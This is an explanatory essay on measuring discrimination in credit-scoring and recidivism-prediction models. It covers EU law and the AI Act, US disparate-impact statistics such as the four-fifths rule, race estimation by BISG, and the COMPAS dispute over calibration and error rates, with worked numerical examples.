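Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell (2021) argue in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* that European case law depends too much on context for a computer to apply. Judges decide case by case which groups to compare, how large a disadvantage must be, and what evidence is enough. The Court of Justice has never set a general threshold like the 80% adverse impact ratio used in American employment guidelines.

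A program with a fixed threshold could not have reproduced the courts' reasoning in the *Seymour-Smith* litigation. British employees needed two years' service to claim unfair dismissal, a condition that 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met. In 1999 the Court of Justice said that these figures did not appear to show a considerable difference, but that a smaller gap might be evidence of discrimination if it persisted for years. A majority of the House of Lords later decided that the gap had persisted long enough, but found the rule justified.

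Wachter and her colleagues think that statistics can help judges, and they propose a standard measure, conditional demographic disparity, as a starting point. It compares a group's share of those refused with its share of those approved, separately within each set of people who are alike in some relevant respect.

Suppose a lender receives applications from 400 migrants and 400 other people, and that migrants more often have large debts.

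| Applicants | Migrants refused | Others refused | Migrants approved | Others approved | Migrant share of refusals | Migrant share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small debts | 20 | 60 | 80 | 240 | 25% | 25% |
| Large debts | 160 | 40 | 140 | 60 | 80% | 70% |
| All | 180 | 100 | 220 | 300 | 64% | 42% |

Overall, migrants make up 64% of refusals and 42% of approvals, a disparity of 22 percentage points. Among applicants with small debts, there is no disparity. Among those with large debts, it is 10 points. Amazon's SageMaker Clarify, a software tool that includes the measure, combines such results into an average weighted by the number of people in each category:

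CDD = Σ (nᵢ / n) × DDᵢ

Here n is the total number of applicants, nᵢ is the number in category i, and DDᵢ is the disparity in that category. Each category has 400 of the 800 applicants, so the result is (½ × 0) + (½ × 10), or 5 points. Most of the original disparity reflects the difference in debts, but some remains unexplained.

The result depends on which characteristics the analyst takes into account. If the two rows were neighbourhoods instead of levels of debt, the arithmetic would be the same, but the smaller figure could hide discrimination that works through neighbourhood. In a disputed case, the court's main task is to decide whether a characteristic is a legitimate reason for different treatment. An average can also hide opposite effects, such as a 10-point disparity against migrants in one category and an equal disparity in their favour in another.

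Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023) argue more broadly, in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*, that fairness metrics rest on moral assumptions which their users often leave unstated. Even so, Wachter and her colleagues' title is too strong if it refers to every kind of discrimination, since a simple program could have found the problem in the Finnish lender's system by changing the sex field. Their argument is strongest for indirect discrimination, especially on the question of justification, because statistics cannot determine how much accuracy justifies a given disadvantage.

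### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers and users of some systems to look for discrimination before anyone complains. It classifies most AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, along with those that authorities use to assess the risk of reoffending. Since February 2025 it has also banned AI systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. The Inspectorate concluded that the ban does not cover OxRec because probation staff also make their own assessment.

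Under the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical records, make human oversight possible, and test for accuracy. They must also examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent them. Lenders and public bodies must assess how these systems will affect fundamental rights before using them. The Act sets no maximum gap in approval rates or error rates, so meeting all these duties does not guarantee compliance with equality law.

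These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and reoffending tools. Public bodies have longer for systems they already use. The Inspectorate, writing before the amendment, gave 2 August 2030 as the deadline for OxRec, though a major redesign could bring the date forward.

The probation service argued that OxRec was not AI because it does not keep learning while in use. The Inspectorate replied that the Act does not require this, and that OxRec qualifies because a statistical method learned its weights from data. It found that STATIC-99R, a tool for assessing sex offenders, does not qualify because people devised its scoring rules. A hand-made checklist can therefore fall outside the Act even if it has the same unequal effect as a statistical model, though equality law applies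 to both.

Testing for ethnic bias usually requires data on ethnicity. EU data protection law treats such data as especially sensitive, as it does data on health and religion, but not data on sex or age. Article 10(5) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems use especially sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the data, keep it from other organisations, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. In its 2025 Digital Omnibus proposal, the European Commission sought to extend this permission to organisations that use AI systems and to systems that are not high-risk.

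Similarly, the Dutch data protection authority told the finance ministry that the country's tax office may use sensitive data in exceptional cases to check for discrimination, according to *Belastingdienst mag bijzondere gegevens gebruiken voor discriminatiecontrole* (Monterie, 2026).

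## Measuring a disparity when race is often unrecorded

The first step of a disparate-impact claim in the United States is to prove a disparity. A borrower needs a figure for each group and an argument that the difference is large enough to matter. Neither ECOA nor the Fair Housing Act sets a formula or a cut-off. Lenders outside the mortgage market usually don't know their applicants' race, which is a more basic problem.

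### From approval rates to a measure of disparity

Statistical parity means equal approval rates. If D = 1 stands for approval and G is the applicant's group, it requires

Pr(D = 1 | G = a) = Pr(D = 1 | G = b) for any two groups a and b.

The lender in the earlier example approves 80% of group A and 50% of group B, so it misses parity by 30 percentage points. The adverse impact ratio for the same two rates is 50 ÷ 80, or 0.625.

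The standardized mean difference compares scores instead of decisions. It is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary between people. The average predicted risk of default is 16% in group A and 25% in group B, and the standard deviation within the groups is about 13.6 points. The standardized mean difference is therefore 9 ÷ 13.6, or 0.66.

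None of these figures shows whether the gap could be due to chance. For that, statisticians divide the gap in approval rates by its standard error, which is roughly how far chance alone would typically move it:

z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the groups' approval rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the overall approval rate. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the gap between 80% and 50% is about 14 standard errors, far too large to be chance. With ten applicants in each group, the same rates mean eight approvals against five, a gap of only 1.4 standard errors that could easily be chance.

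In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a jury-selection case, the Supreme Court suggested that a gap of more than two or three standard deviations would make a social scientist doubt that chance was the cause. Courts have since used that range in employment cases. If two groups have the same chance of approval, a gap of two standard errors or more will appear about one time in twenty.

### The four-fifths rule

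The best-known cut-off comes from employment law. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (Kirat, Tambou et al., 2022) traces it to guidelines that California issued in 1972. Four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted it in 1978 in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The Guidelines cover hiring and promotion, not lending, but lenders have borrowed the cut-off.

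According to the EEOC (2024), federal agencies will "generally" regard a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. A smaller gap can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged members of the group from applying. Even a gap that crosses the four-fifths threshold may not count if it is based on small numbers, or if special recruiting has made a group's applicants atypical.

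Even then, the employer can defend the procedure with a validation study, which tests whether the procedure measures something the job requires. The ratio therefore helps an agency decide what to investigate.

The four-fifths rule makes many mistakes as a screen when numbers are small. If an employer tosses a coin to decide whether to select each of ten men and ten women, one sex's selection rate will fall below four-fifths of the other's about 56% of the time. *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* showed that the rule can often find a disparity where none exists and miss a real one. Simulations in *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact* also produced many false alarms, and adding a significance test removed many of them.

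The rule can also miss a large difference when nearly everyone succeeds. A lender that approves 99% of one group and 96% of another has an adverse impact ratio of 0.97 and passes easily. But it refuses 1% of the first group and 4% of the second, so members of the second group are four times as likely to be refused.

| Approval rates | Applicants in each group | Adverse impact ratio | Gap in standard errors |
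|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 50% | 1,000 | 0.625 | 14.1 |
| 80% and 50% | 10 | 0.625 | 1.4 |
| 99% and 96% | 1,000 | 0.97 | 4.3 |

The last row resembles a real case, *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014). The Boston police tested officers' hair for drugs, and over eight years about 1.3% of the tests on Black officers and cadets were positive for cocaine, compared with 0.3% for white ones. Around 99% of both groups passed, but a federal appeals court held that the officers had proved a disparity because the difference was too large to be due to chance.

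Significance tests have the opposite weakness. If a lender approves 80% of a million applicants from one group and 79.8% of a million from another, the gap is 3.5 standard errors, although it affects only two applicants in every thousand. Chien and colleagues report that courts generally want a disparity to be both statistically and practically significant. Courts have no fixed test for practical significance, so two judges can reach different conclusions from the same figures.

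### The Guidelines in 2026

The Office of Legal Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), advised the EEOC in June that the Guidelines are unconstitutional. It argued that they threaten employers with liability for unequal effects regardless of likely intent, and so push employers to make decisions by race. The concern has some basis, because an employer with a ratio of 0.78 could meet the cut-off by hiring a few more people from one group without improving its test. But doing so openly would be disparate treatment, and the Guidelines let an employer keep a test that it can validate.

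The Office of Personnel Management then removed references to the Guidelines from federal hiring rules, effective 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. The EEOC planned to rescind its own interpretive guidelines in November, effective January 2027. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) notes that this would leave disparate-impact liability under Title VII in place and would not bind other agencies. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has since sent the rescission to the White House for review.

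The EEOC had already taken down its guidance on applying the four-fifths rule to hiring software, according to the National Law Review. In that guidance, the EEOC had called the rule a good starting point but warned that passing it was not enough (Byte Back, *EEOC Issues Guidance on Assessing AI Employment Tools Under Title VII*, 2023). Courts never depended on the rule. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), four Supreme Court justices wrote that it had served courts only as a rule of thumb.

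### How a screening rule became a definition

Many machine-learning researchers know the rule from Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2015), who wrote *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact*. They define a dataset as having disparate impact if

Pr(C = yes | X = 0) ÷ Pr(C = yes | X = 1) ≤ 0.8,

where C is the decision, X = 0 is the minority group and X = 1 is the majority. The formula has no place for a significance test, the employer's justification or a less discriminatory alternative.

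Feldman and colleagues needed a fixed target for their proof that a model can produce a ratio of 0.8 or less only if its inputs predict the protected attribute well enough. How well they must predict it depends partly on how many people from the minority group the model selects. A developer could therefore test a dataset by trying to predict the attribute from the other inputs, and certify the dataset if the attempt failed. If the attempt succeeded, the developer could "repair" the inputs by shifting each group's values towards a common distribution while keeping people in the same order within their group.

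The theorem is useful, but the name "disparate impact" is misleading. Under this definition, a lender with a ratio of 0.7 and a sound justification has disparate impact, while the lender that refuses one group four times as often does not. Later work has spread the confusion. The AI Fairness 360 toolkit calls the ratio itself "disparate impact", and Kirat and colleagues write that a ratio below 80% indicates discrimination. Chien and colleagues criticise the emphasis on the rule but state that the Supreme Court endorsed it in *Griggs*, which the Court decided seven years before the Guidelines appeared.

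### Choices that change the result

An analyst first has to decide whom to compare. Most compare applicants, but a rule can also deter people from applying. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), a challenge to Alabama's minimum height and weight for prison guards, the Supreme Court accepted national figures showing that the minimums would exclude about 41% of women and less than 1% of men. It accepted these figures rather than applicant data because women who knew they were too small might not have applied.

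Using applicants as the denominator can also make a lender look worse for trying to reach more people. Suppose the lender in the two-group example advertises to group B and attracts 500 more applicants, of whom it approves 150. Group B now receives 650 loans instead of 500, but its approval rate falls from 50% to 43%, and the adverse impact ratio falls from 0.625 to 0.54. This is one reason the Guidelines make an exception for special recruiting.

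The analyst must next choose which differences between applicants to control for, or hold constant. In the two-group example, the lender's decisions depend only on the risk band, so an analyst who compares people in the same band will find no disparity. Likewise, an analyst who controls for a model's own score will find no disparity if the model applies one threshold to everyone, however its developer chose the inputs.

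Statistical controls make sense when the complaint is that loan officers treated similar applicants differently, but when the complaint is about the model, they can remove the effect that the claimant wants to measure. If an analyst had controlled for the default rate of each applicant's school in the Earnest case, the results would not have shown the disparity caused by that variable. A court should first measure the disparity without controlling for the challenged variable, and then consider the lender's reasons for using it. Conditional demographic disparity, the measure proposed for European cases, raises the same problem.

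An analyst must also choose whether to measure the disparity in scores or in decisions. If the lender in the example raised its threshold above 40%, it would approve everyone and its adverse impact ratio would be 1. The standardized mean difference in scores would still be 0.66, and if the lender set interest rates by risk, group B would pay more on average. The ratio suits a dispute about refusals, while the difference in scores gives some indication of the disparity that would result if the lender moved its threshold or used the score for another purpose.

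A disparity at one stage of a decision process can disappear by the end. The Guidelines tell agencies to look first at the whole process and usually to stop there if it shows no adverse impact. The Supreme Court rejected that approach as a defence for employers in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). Connecticut used a written test to decide which employees to consider for promotion. About 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed, a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 23% of all Black candidates and 13.5% of all white candidates. The Court held that the Black candidates who had failed the test could still sue, because Title VII protects individuals and promoting other Black candidates did not help them.

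*The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) found that lenders use both adverse impact ratios and standardized mean differences, without official guidance from regulators on which to choose.

### Inferring race from a name and an address

All of these calculations require knowing each applicant's group. Mortgage lenders must ask for race and ethnicity so that regulators can monitor the lenders, but Regulation B generally forbids other lenders from asking. It makes an exception for certain tests that lenders run to check their own compliance. Lenders that want to measure racial disparities in car loans or credit cards therefore usually estimate race.

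The standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which Elliott, Morrison and colleagues introduced in 2009 for health insurers that lacked data on race. It combines two facts from the US census: the racial make-up of people with a given surname, and where members of each group live. For a person with surname s who lives in area g, the probability of belonging to group r is

Pr(r | s, g) = Pr(r | s) × Pr(g | r) ÷ Σₖ [Pr(k | s) × Pr(g | k)],

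where the sum covers every group k.

In a hypothetical example, 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black, 50% are white and 10% belong to other groups. She lives in an area with 1,200 Black residents, 1,000 white residents and 450 others. If the country has 40 million Black people, 200 million white people and 90 million others, the area contains 30 of every million of the country's Black people, but 5 of every million in each of the other groups.

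| Group | Share of people with the surname | Residents of the area per million of the group | Product | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 40% | 30 | 12.0 | 80% |
| White | 50% | 5 | 2.5 | 17% |
| Other | 10% | 5 | 0.5 | 3% |

Based on her surname alone, she is probably white, but adding her address raises the estimated probability that she is Black to 80%. The calculation uses the share of each group that lives in the area, not the area's racial make-up, because the surname figures already reflect how large each group is nationally.

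BISG assumes that surname and address are unrelated within a racial group, and that applicants resemble the general population. Neither assumption is quite true. For instance, a Black woman who takes a white husband's surname may be more likely than other Black women to live in a mainly white area, so her surname and address can both lead BISG to underestimate the probability that she is Black.

The method works only for attributes that can be inferred from names and addresses. Wang points out that American neighbourhoods are often segregated by race but not by gender. Addresses therefore help little in inferring a person's sex, so analysts use first names instead. Names and addresses also don't show whether someone with a Mexican surname is a US citizen.

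Regulators have relied on these estimates in large cases. In 2013 the CFPB and the Justice Department alleged that car dealers working with Ally, a large lender, had added more to the interest rates of Black, Hispanic and Asian borrowers than to those of white borrowers. Ally had no record of race, so the agencies estimated it from names and addresses. Ally agreed to pay $80 million to about 235,000 borrowers, plus an $18 million penalty. The CFPB published its version of the method in 2014, and Black and colleagues report that many lenders took this as tacit approval. Chien and colleagues report that Meta's 2022 settlement with the Justice Department over housing advertisements also specified a form of BISG.

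### How estimated race distorts the gap

An analyst can use BISG probabilities in two ways, which can give quite different estimates of a disparity. One is to assign a person to a group when the probability of membership passes a threshold, such as 80%, and then compare the groups. The other is to count a person with an 80% probability of being Black and a 20% probability of being white as 0.8 of a Black applicant and 0.2 of a white one.

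Suppose a lender has 1,000 Black and 1,000 white applicants in two districts. The analyst estimates race from the district alone, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

| District | Black applicants | White applicants | Black applicants approved | White applicants approved | All applicants approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | 800 | 200 | 480 (60%) | 140 (70%) | 620 (62%) |
| West | 200 | 800 | 160 (80%) | 720 (90%) | 880 (88%) |

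The true approval rates are 64% for Black applicants and 86% for white applicants. The analyst sees only the last column and knows that East is 80% Black and West is 80% white. Using an 80% threshold, she treats everyone in East as Black and everyone in West as white, so she estimates the rates as 62% and 88%. With weighting, she estimates the Black approval rate as (0.8 × 62) + (0.2 × 88), or 67.2%, and the white rate as 82.8%.

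| Method | Black approval rate | White approval rate | Gap in points | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded race | 64% | 86% | 22 | 0.74 |
| Threshold of 80% | 62% | 88% | 26 | 0.70 |
| Weighting | 67.2% | 82.8% | 15.6 | 0.81 |

The threshold exaggerates the gap, and weighting understates it so much that the estimated approval rates pass the four-fifths rule. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019) explain both errors in *Fairness Under Unawareness*. The threshold leaves out Black applicants in mainly white areas, who in this example are approved more often than those in East. Weighting assigns everyone in a district the same approval rate, so it misses the 10-point gap between Black and white applicants within each district.

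For weighting, they give the error as a formula. If B = 1 for Black applicants and Z is the information used to estimate race, then

estimated Black approval rate − true rate = −E[Cov(D, B | Z)] ÷ Pr(B = 1).

The covariance, Cov, measures how approval varies with race among people with the same Z. In each district it is 0.8 × 0.2 × (−0.10), or −0.016. Half of all applicants are Black, so the error is 0.016 ÷ 0.5, or 3.2 percentage points, the difference between 67.2% and 64%. If race made no difference to approval within a district, weighting would be exactly right.

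Chen and colleagues also tested the two methods on public mortgage data that recorded race, estimating race from location alone. The threshold method generally overstated the disparity, by an amount that depended heavily on the threshold, while weighting tended to understate it.

With other data, BISG can hide much of a disparity. *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?* (Greenwald, Howell and colleagues, 2024), a study of small-business lending, found large errors in BISG's predictions for Black Americans. These errors reduced the measured racial gap in loan approvals by 43%. They were also related to applicants' social and economic circumstances, so a larger sample would not cancel them out.

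Without further assumptions, the data may not even show which group is worse off. In the two-district example, the approval totals and racial shares are consistent with anything from a 50-point gap in favour of white applicants to a 14-point gap in favour of Black applicants. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2022) develops general methods for calculating such ranges.

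*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2023) obtained a narrower range by combining weighting with a second method, which fits a straight line relating the outcome to the probability of being Black. In the example, approval falls by 26 points as that probability rises from 20% to 80%, so the line implies a gap of about 43 points between 0% and 100%. If Black applicants do worse than white applicants within districts, and applicants of either race do worse in East, the true gap must lie between the weighting estimate of 15.6 points and the line's estimate of 43. With this approach, the paper found that the US tax authority audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

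That range was enough to establish a large disparity in tax audits. For the lender in the example, the adverse impact ratio could be from 0.55 to 0.81, so the analyst could not tell whether the lender passed the four-fifths rule. To find out, she would need the recorded race of at least a sample of applicants.

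## Calibration, error rates and the dispute over COMPAS

Approval rates show how often a lender refuses each group, but not how many of those refusals were mistakes. Measuring mistakes requires comparing decisions with what people later did. Analysts can make that comparison in several ways, which can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model, as happened in 2016 with COMPAS, the risk assessment tool in *Loomis*.

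### Three criteria as formulas

Let S be a person's score, t the threshold, G the person's group and Y = 1 the outcome the model predicts, such as default or rearrest. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls a score calibrated if, for every value s,

Pr(Y = 1 | S = s, G = a) = Pr(Y = 1 | S = s, G = b).

Predictive parity makes the same comparison for everyone above the threshold:

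Pr(Y = 1 | S > t, G = a) = Pr(Y = 1 | S > t, G = b).

Each side is the positive predictive value (PPV), here the share of flagged people who turn out to have the predicted outcome.

Equalized odds, which Chouldechova calls error rate balance, compares people who had the same outcome. It requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates:

Pr(S > t | Y = 0, G = a) = Pr(S > t | Y = 0, G = b), and

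Pr(S ≤ t | Y = 1, G = a) = Pr(S ≤ t | Y = 1, G = b).

Calibration does not guarantee predictive parity. Suppose a lender refuses everyone whose risk score is 40% or 60%. If nine in ten refused applicants in group A score 40% and nine in ten in group B score 60%, then 42% of those refused in group A and 58% in group B would have defaulted, even though each score corresponds to the same default risk in both groups.

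The lender in the two-group example has only one band above its threshold, so it satisfies both criteria, but it fails equalized odds by a wide margin.

| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default, among approved applicants | 10% | 10% |
| Would default, among refused applicants (PPV) | 40% | 40% |
| Refused, among those who would repay (false positive rate) | 120 of 840 (14%) | 300 of 750 (40%) |
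| Approved, among those who would default (false negative rate) | 80 of 160 (50%) | 50 of 250 (20%) |

Among applicants who would repay, those from group B are nearly three times as likely to be refused as those from group A, even though the lender treats everyone in the same band identically and never sees their group.

### Why the criteria conflict

Chouldechova explains this pattern with a formula that follows from the definitions. Take a group of N people with base rate p, so that pN of them have the predicted outcome. The model flags all of these except the false negatives, which gives pN(1 − FNR) true positives, where FNR is the false negative rate. For every true positive there are (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV false positives. Dividing the number of false positives by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome gives the false positive rate, FPR:

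FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − FNR).

For group A, this is (0.16 ÷ 0.84) × (0.6 ÷ 0.4) × 0.5, or 14%. For group B, it is (0.25 ÷ 0.75) × (0.6 ÷ 0.4) × 0.8, or 40%. Both match the table.

If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, the formula shows that they cannot match on both false positive rate and false negative rate. The exceptions are extreme cases, such as a model that never flags anyone wrongly. A developer can equalise any two of these three quantities, but the third will then differ.

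Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, without any threshold. They require a slightly stronger form of calibration, in which, for example, 30% of the people in each group with a score of 30% have the outcome. They also require people with the outcome to have the same average score in both groups, and people without it to have the same average score in both groups. In the two-group example, those who would repay have an average score of 14% in A and 22% in B, while those who would default have an average score of 25% in A and 34% in B.

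A little algebra shows why these conditions conflict. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate. If x is the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it, then p = (1 − p)x + py, which rearranges to

p ÷ (1 − p) = x ÷ (1 − y).

If x and y are the same for both groups, p must be too, unless prediction is perfect, in which case x = 0, y = 1 and the fraction on the right has no value. All three conditions can therefore hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. When base rates are equal, a developer can always satisfy the conditions by giving everyone the same score, although that score would not distinguish between people. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that coming close to all three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The theorem also applies to a judge who estimates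 risk without a computer.

A calibrated score can still lead to equal error rates, although some readers take these results to mean that it can't. Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023) correct this misreading in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*. The two requirements conflict when they apply to the same thing, but a lender can keep a calibrated score and change how it uses the score.

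For instance, the lender could refuse all of group A's high-band applicants plus a random 18% of its low-band applicants, and refuse a random 74% of group B's high-band applicants. In both groups it would then refuse 29% of those who would repay and approve 41% of those who would default. The score would still be calibrated, but the lender would turn away about 141 low-risk applicants from group A and lend to about 132 people from group B whose risk is twice its break-even point. Predictive parity would fail, because 28% of the refused applicants in A and 40% of those in B would have defaulted. The lender would also have to base its decisions partly on group membership, which would be disparate treatment if the groups were defined by race.

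### ProPublica and Northpointe

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, disputed the analysis. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how the reporters used a public-records request to get the scores of 18,610 people scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They kept only the 11,757 people scored before trial, because the county used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release at that stage. They then used names and dates of birth to match these people to criminal records up to 1 April 2016.

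The reporters counted someone as a reoffender if police arrested them for a new crime within two years, excluding traffic tickets and missed court dates. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and Northpointe labels 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica treated a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending. Its main comparison covered 7,214 people, of whom 6,150 were Black or white.

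| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Medium or high score, among those with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| Low score, among those with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest, among those with a medium or high score | 63% | 59% |
| New arrest, among those with a low score | 35% | 29% |

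ProPublica emphasised the error rates in the third and fourth rows. Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. When the reporters adjusted for age, sex, earlier crimes and later arrests, Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get such a score.

Northpointe defended COMPAS by citing its predictive parity, since defendants with medium or high scores were about equally likely to be arrested again in both groups. Other critics of ProPublica, led by the criminologist Anthony Flores, found that COMPAS was also calibrated by race. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes the now usual view that each side was right about a different measure.

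That verdict is arithmetically correct. With base rates of 51% and 39%, a tool with equal predictive values had to have unequal error rates. Chouldechova calculated that lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the white rate, while giving both groups the same PPV of 59%, would have required COMPAS to miss about 70% of the Black defendants who were later arrested again, instead of 28%.

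Chouldechova also considered how this gap could affect punishment if every defendant with a medium or high score received an extra year in their sentence. Among people who would not be arrested again, Black defendants would serve an average of 0.214 years (about two and a half months) longer than white defendants, because their false positive rate is 21.4 percentage points higher. She calls this disparate impact, but a court would also ask whether the sentencing policy was justified.

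COMPAS fell short on Northpointe's preferred test when men were compared with women. In ProPublica's data, 61% of men with a high score were arrested again within two years, compared with 48% of women. Northpointe sold a separate version of COMPAS for women, but Broward County did not use it.

### Errors in the data

Many later fairness studies have used ProPublica's records, which have serious defects. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the reporters had applied their two-year cut-off inconsistently. Because their records ended in April 2016, they could not follow anyone scored after April 2014 for a full two years. They removed those people from the data only if they had not been rearrested.

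The mistake made the base rates and predictive values too high. It should have had little effect on the error rates, because the false positive rate is calculated only from people with no new arrest, and the false negative rate only from people with one. Correcting the mistake therefore changes ProPublica's main comparison, which was of error rates, less than it changes the predictive values of 63% and 59%.

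ProPublica also checked a random sample of 400 matches between scores and criminal records and found that almost 4% were wrong. A deeper difficulty is that researchers can rarely find a valid measure of the crimes people actually commit, as *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) points out.

### Error rates and the distribution of risk

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that unequal error rates are a poor sign of discrimination even when the data are perfect. A false positive rate depends both on how risk is distributed within a group and on how a decision-maker treats people near the threshold. They call this the problem of infra-marginality. In the two-group example, 40% of group B's repayers are in the high band, compared with 14% of group A's, and this difference alone produces the gap in error rates.

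The false positive rate can also improve without helping anyone. Suppose police in Broward County had arrested another 1,000 Black people who posed little risk, COMPAS had given them all low scores, and none had been arrested again. The false positive rate for Black defendants would have fallen from 805 in 1,795 (45%) to 805 in 2,795 (29%). The same 805 people would still have had medium or high scores, and 1,000 more people would have been arrested.

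Corbett-Davies and Goel prefer applying a single threshold to accurate risk estimates. They do not consider calibration sufficient, because the crude score in their redlining example can satisfy it. Their position is a good answer to anyone who defines fairness as equal error rates, but it leaves open whether the risk estimates are accurate.

### Rearrest as a measure of crime

ProPublica and Northpointe both used arrests to measure reoffending. If police are more likely to catch reoffenders from one group, the recorded outcomes will be biased, a problem known as label bias.

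Suppose that 40% of people in each of two groups reoffend, and that police arrest half of the reoffenders in one group and three-quarters in the other. The recorded base rates will be 20% and 30%. A tool that predicts arrests accurately will give the more heavily policed group higher scores, even though both groups reoffend at the same rate. The tool will also pass a calibration test, because the test uses the same arrest records.

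Label bias also distorts error rates. In the less policed group, 200 of the 800 people with no new arrest did reoffend, compared with 100 of 700 in the other group. Some of the apparent false positives are therefore correct predictions, and their share differs between the groups. Chouldechova acknowledges that this could make her comparisons misleading. She cites FBI figures showing that police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes.

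Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that models trained on arrests can overstate the risk posed by minorities, especially for minor offences such as drug use. They suggest predicting arrests for violent crime, which researchers believe are less biased, though these arrests are rarer and so give developers less data. ProPublica also found that COMPAS's separate scale for violence wrongly flagged Black defendants about twice as often as white defendants, so biased enforcement of minor offences probably does not explain the whole gap.

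### Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's causal study

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) focus on biased arrests in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*. They argue that race causes higher COMPAS scores, that common models amplify this bias, and that correcting it need not reduce the kind of accuracy society cares about.

One study estimated the effect of race on 60,789 COMPAS scores from ProPublica's data, using three methods of comparing Black people with otherwise similar people. One method gives more weight to underrepresented kinds of people until the two groups have similar characteristics. Another matches individuals and drops those without a close match. The third, called a causal forest, uses many decision trees to sort people into similar sets and compares scores within each set. Depending on the method, Black people's scores were 12% to 19% higher than those of similar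 people of other races.

These methods can isolate the effect of race only if the data include everything else that affects both race and scores. The article states that the comparison accounts for criminal history, but its list of variables contains no count of earlier arrests or convictions. The list includes sex, year of birth, marital status, language and custody status. If the analysis used only the listed variables, part of the 12% to 19% could reflect differences in criminal records.

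Including criminal records would not settle the matter. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025), another causal study of COMPAS, allows that earlier arrests might be either a separate influence that analysts should hold constant or one of the ways race affects the score. If biased policing gave someone a longer record, holding the record constant would hide part of race's effect. COMPAS does not take race as an input, so race can affect the score only through other facts, such as earlier arrests.

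To test for amplification, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai trained a logistic regression on the data. COMPAS was 2.1 times as likely to rate Black people high risk as other people, and the new model was 2.7 times as likely. They attribute about a fifth of the final disparity to the model and the rest to the data.

The test does not support so strong a conclusion. ProPublica's records contain the scores that COMPAS produced in Broward County, not the data that Northpointe used to build it. The regression therefore shows what can happen when one model imitates another, but not how far COMPAS amplified bias in its own training data.

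A simpler mechanism could also have caused the increase. Suppose COMPAS rates 60% of people with one kind of record high risk and 40% of people with another, whatever their race. If 60% of Black people and 40% of other people have the first kind of record, COMPAS will rate 52% of Black people and 48% of other people high risk. A model that gives everyone the more likely label will rate everyone with the first kind of record high risk and nobody else, which is 60% of Black people and 40% of other people. The gap grows from 4 points to 20 because the model turns probabilities into yes-or-no answers.

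The article compares its ratios with the 80% cut-off in employment law's four-fifths rule, but that rule concerns favourable decisions. If a tool rates 40% of Black people and 19% of others high risk, the article's ratio is 19 ÷ 40, or 0.48. The ratio of low-risk ratings is 60 ÷ 81, or 0.74, which is still below four-fifths but much closer to it.

### Whether fairness reduces accuracy

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai then adjusted their model to satisfy statistical parity. Its accuracy fell from 76% to 53% for Black people and from 82% to 78% for others. They argue that this loss need not matter, because accuracy was measured against a biased label. If arrest records overstate Black people's risk by about as much as the adjustment lowers it, the adjusted model could be just as good at predicting crime.

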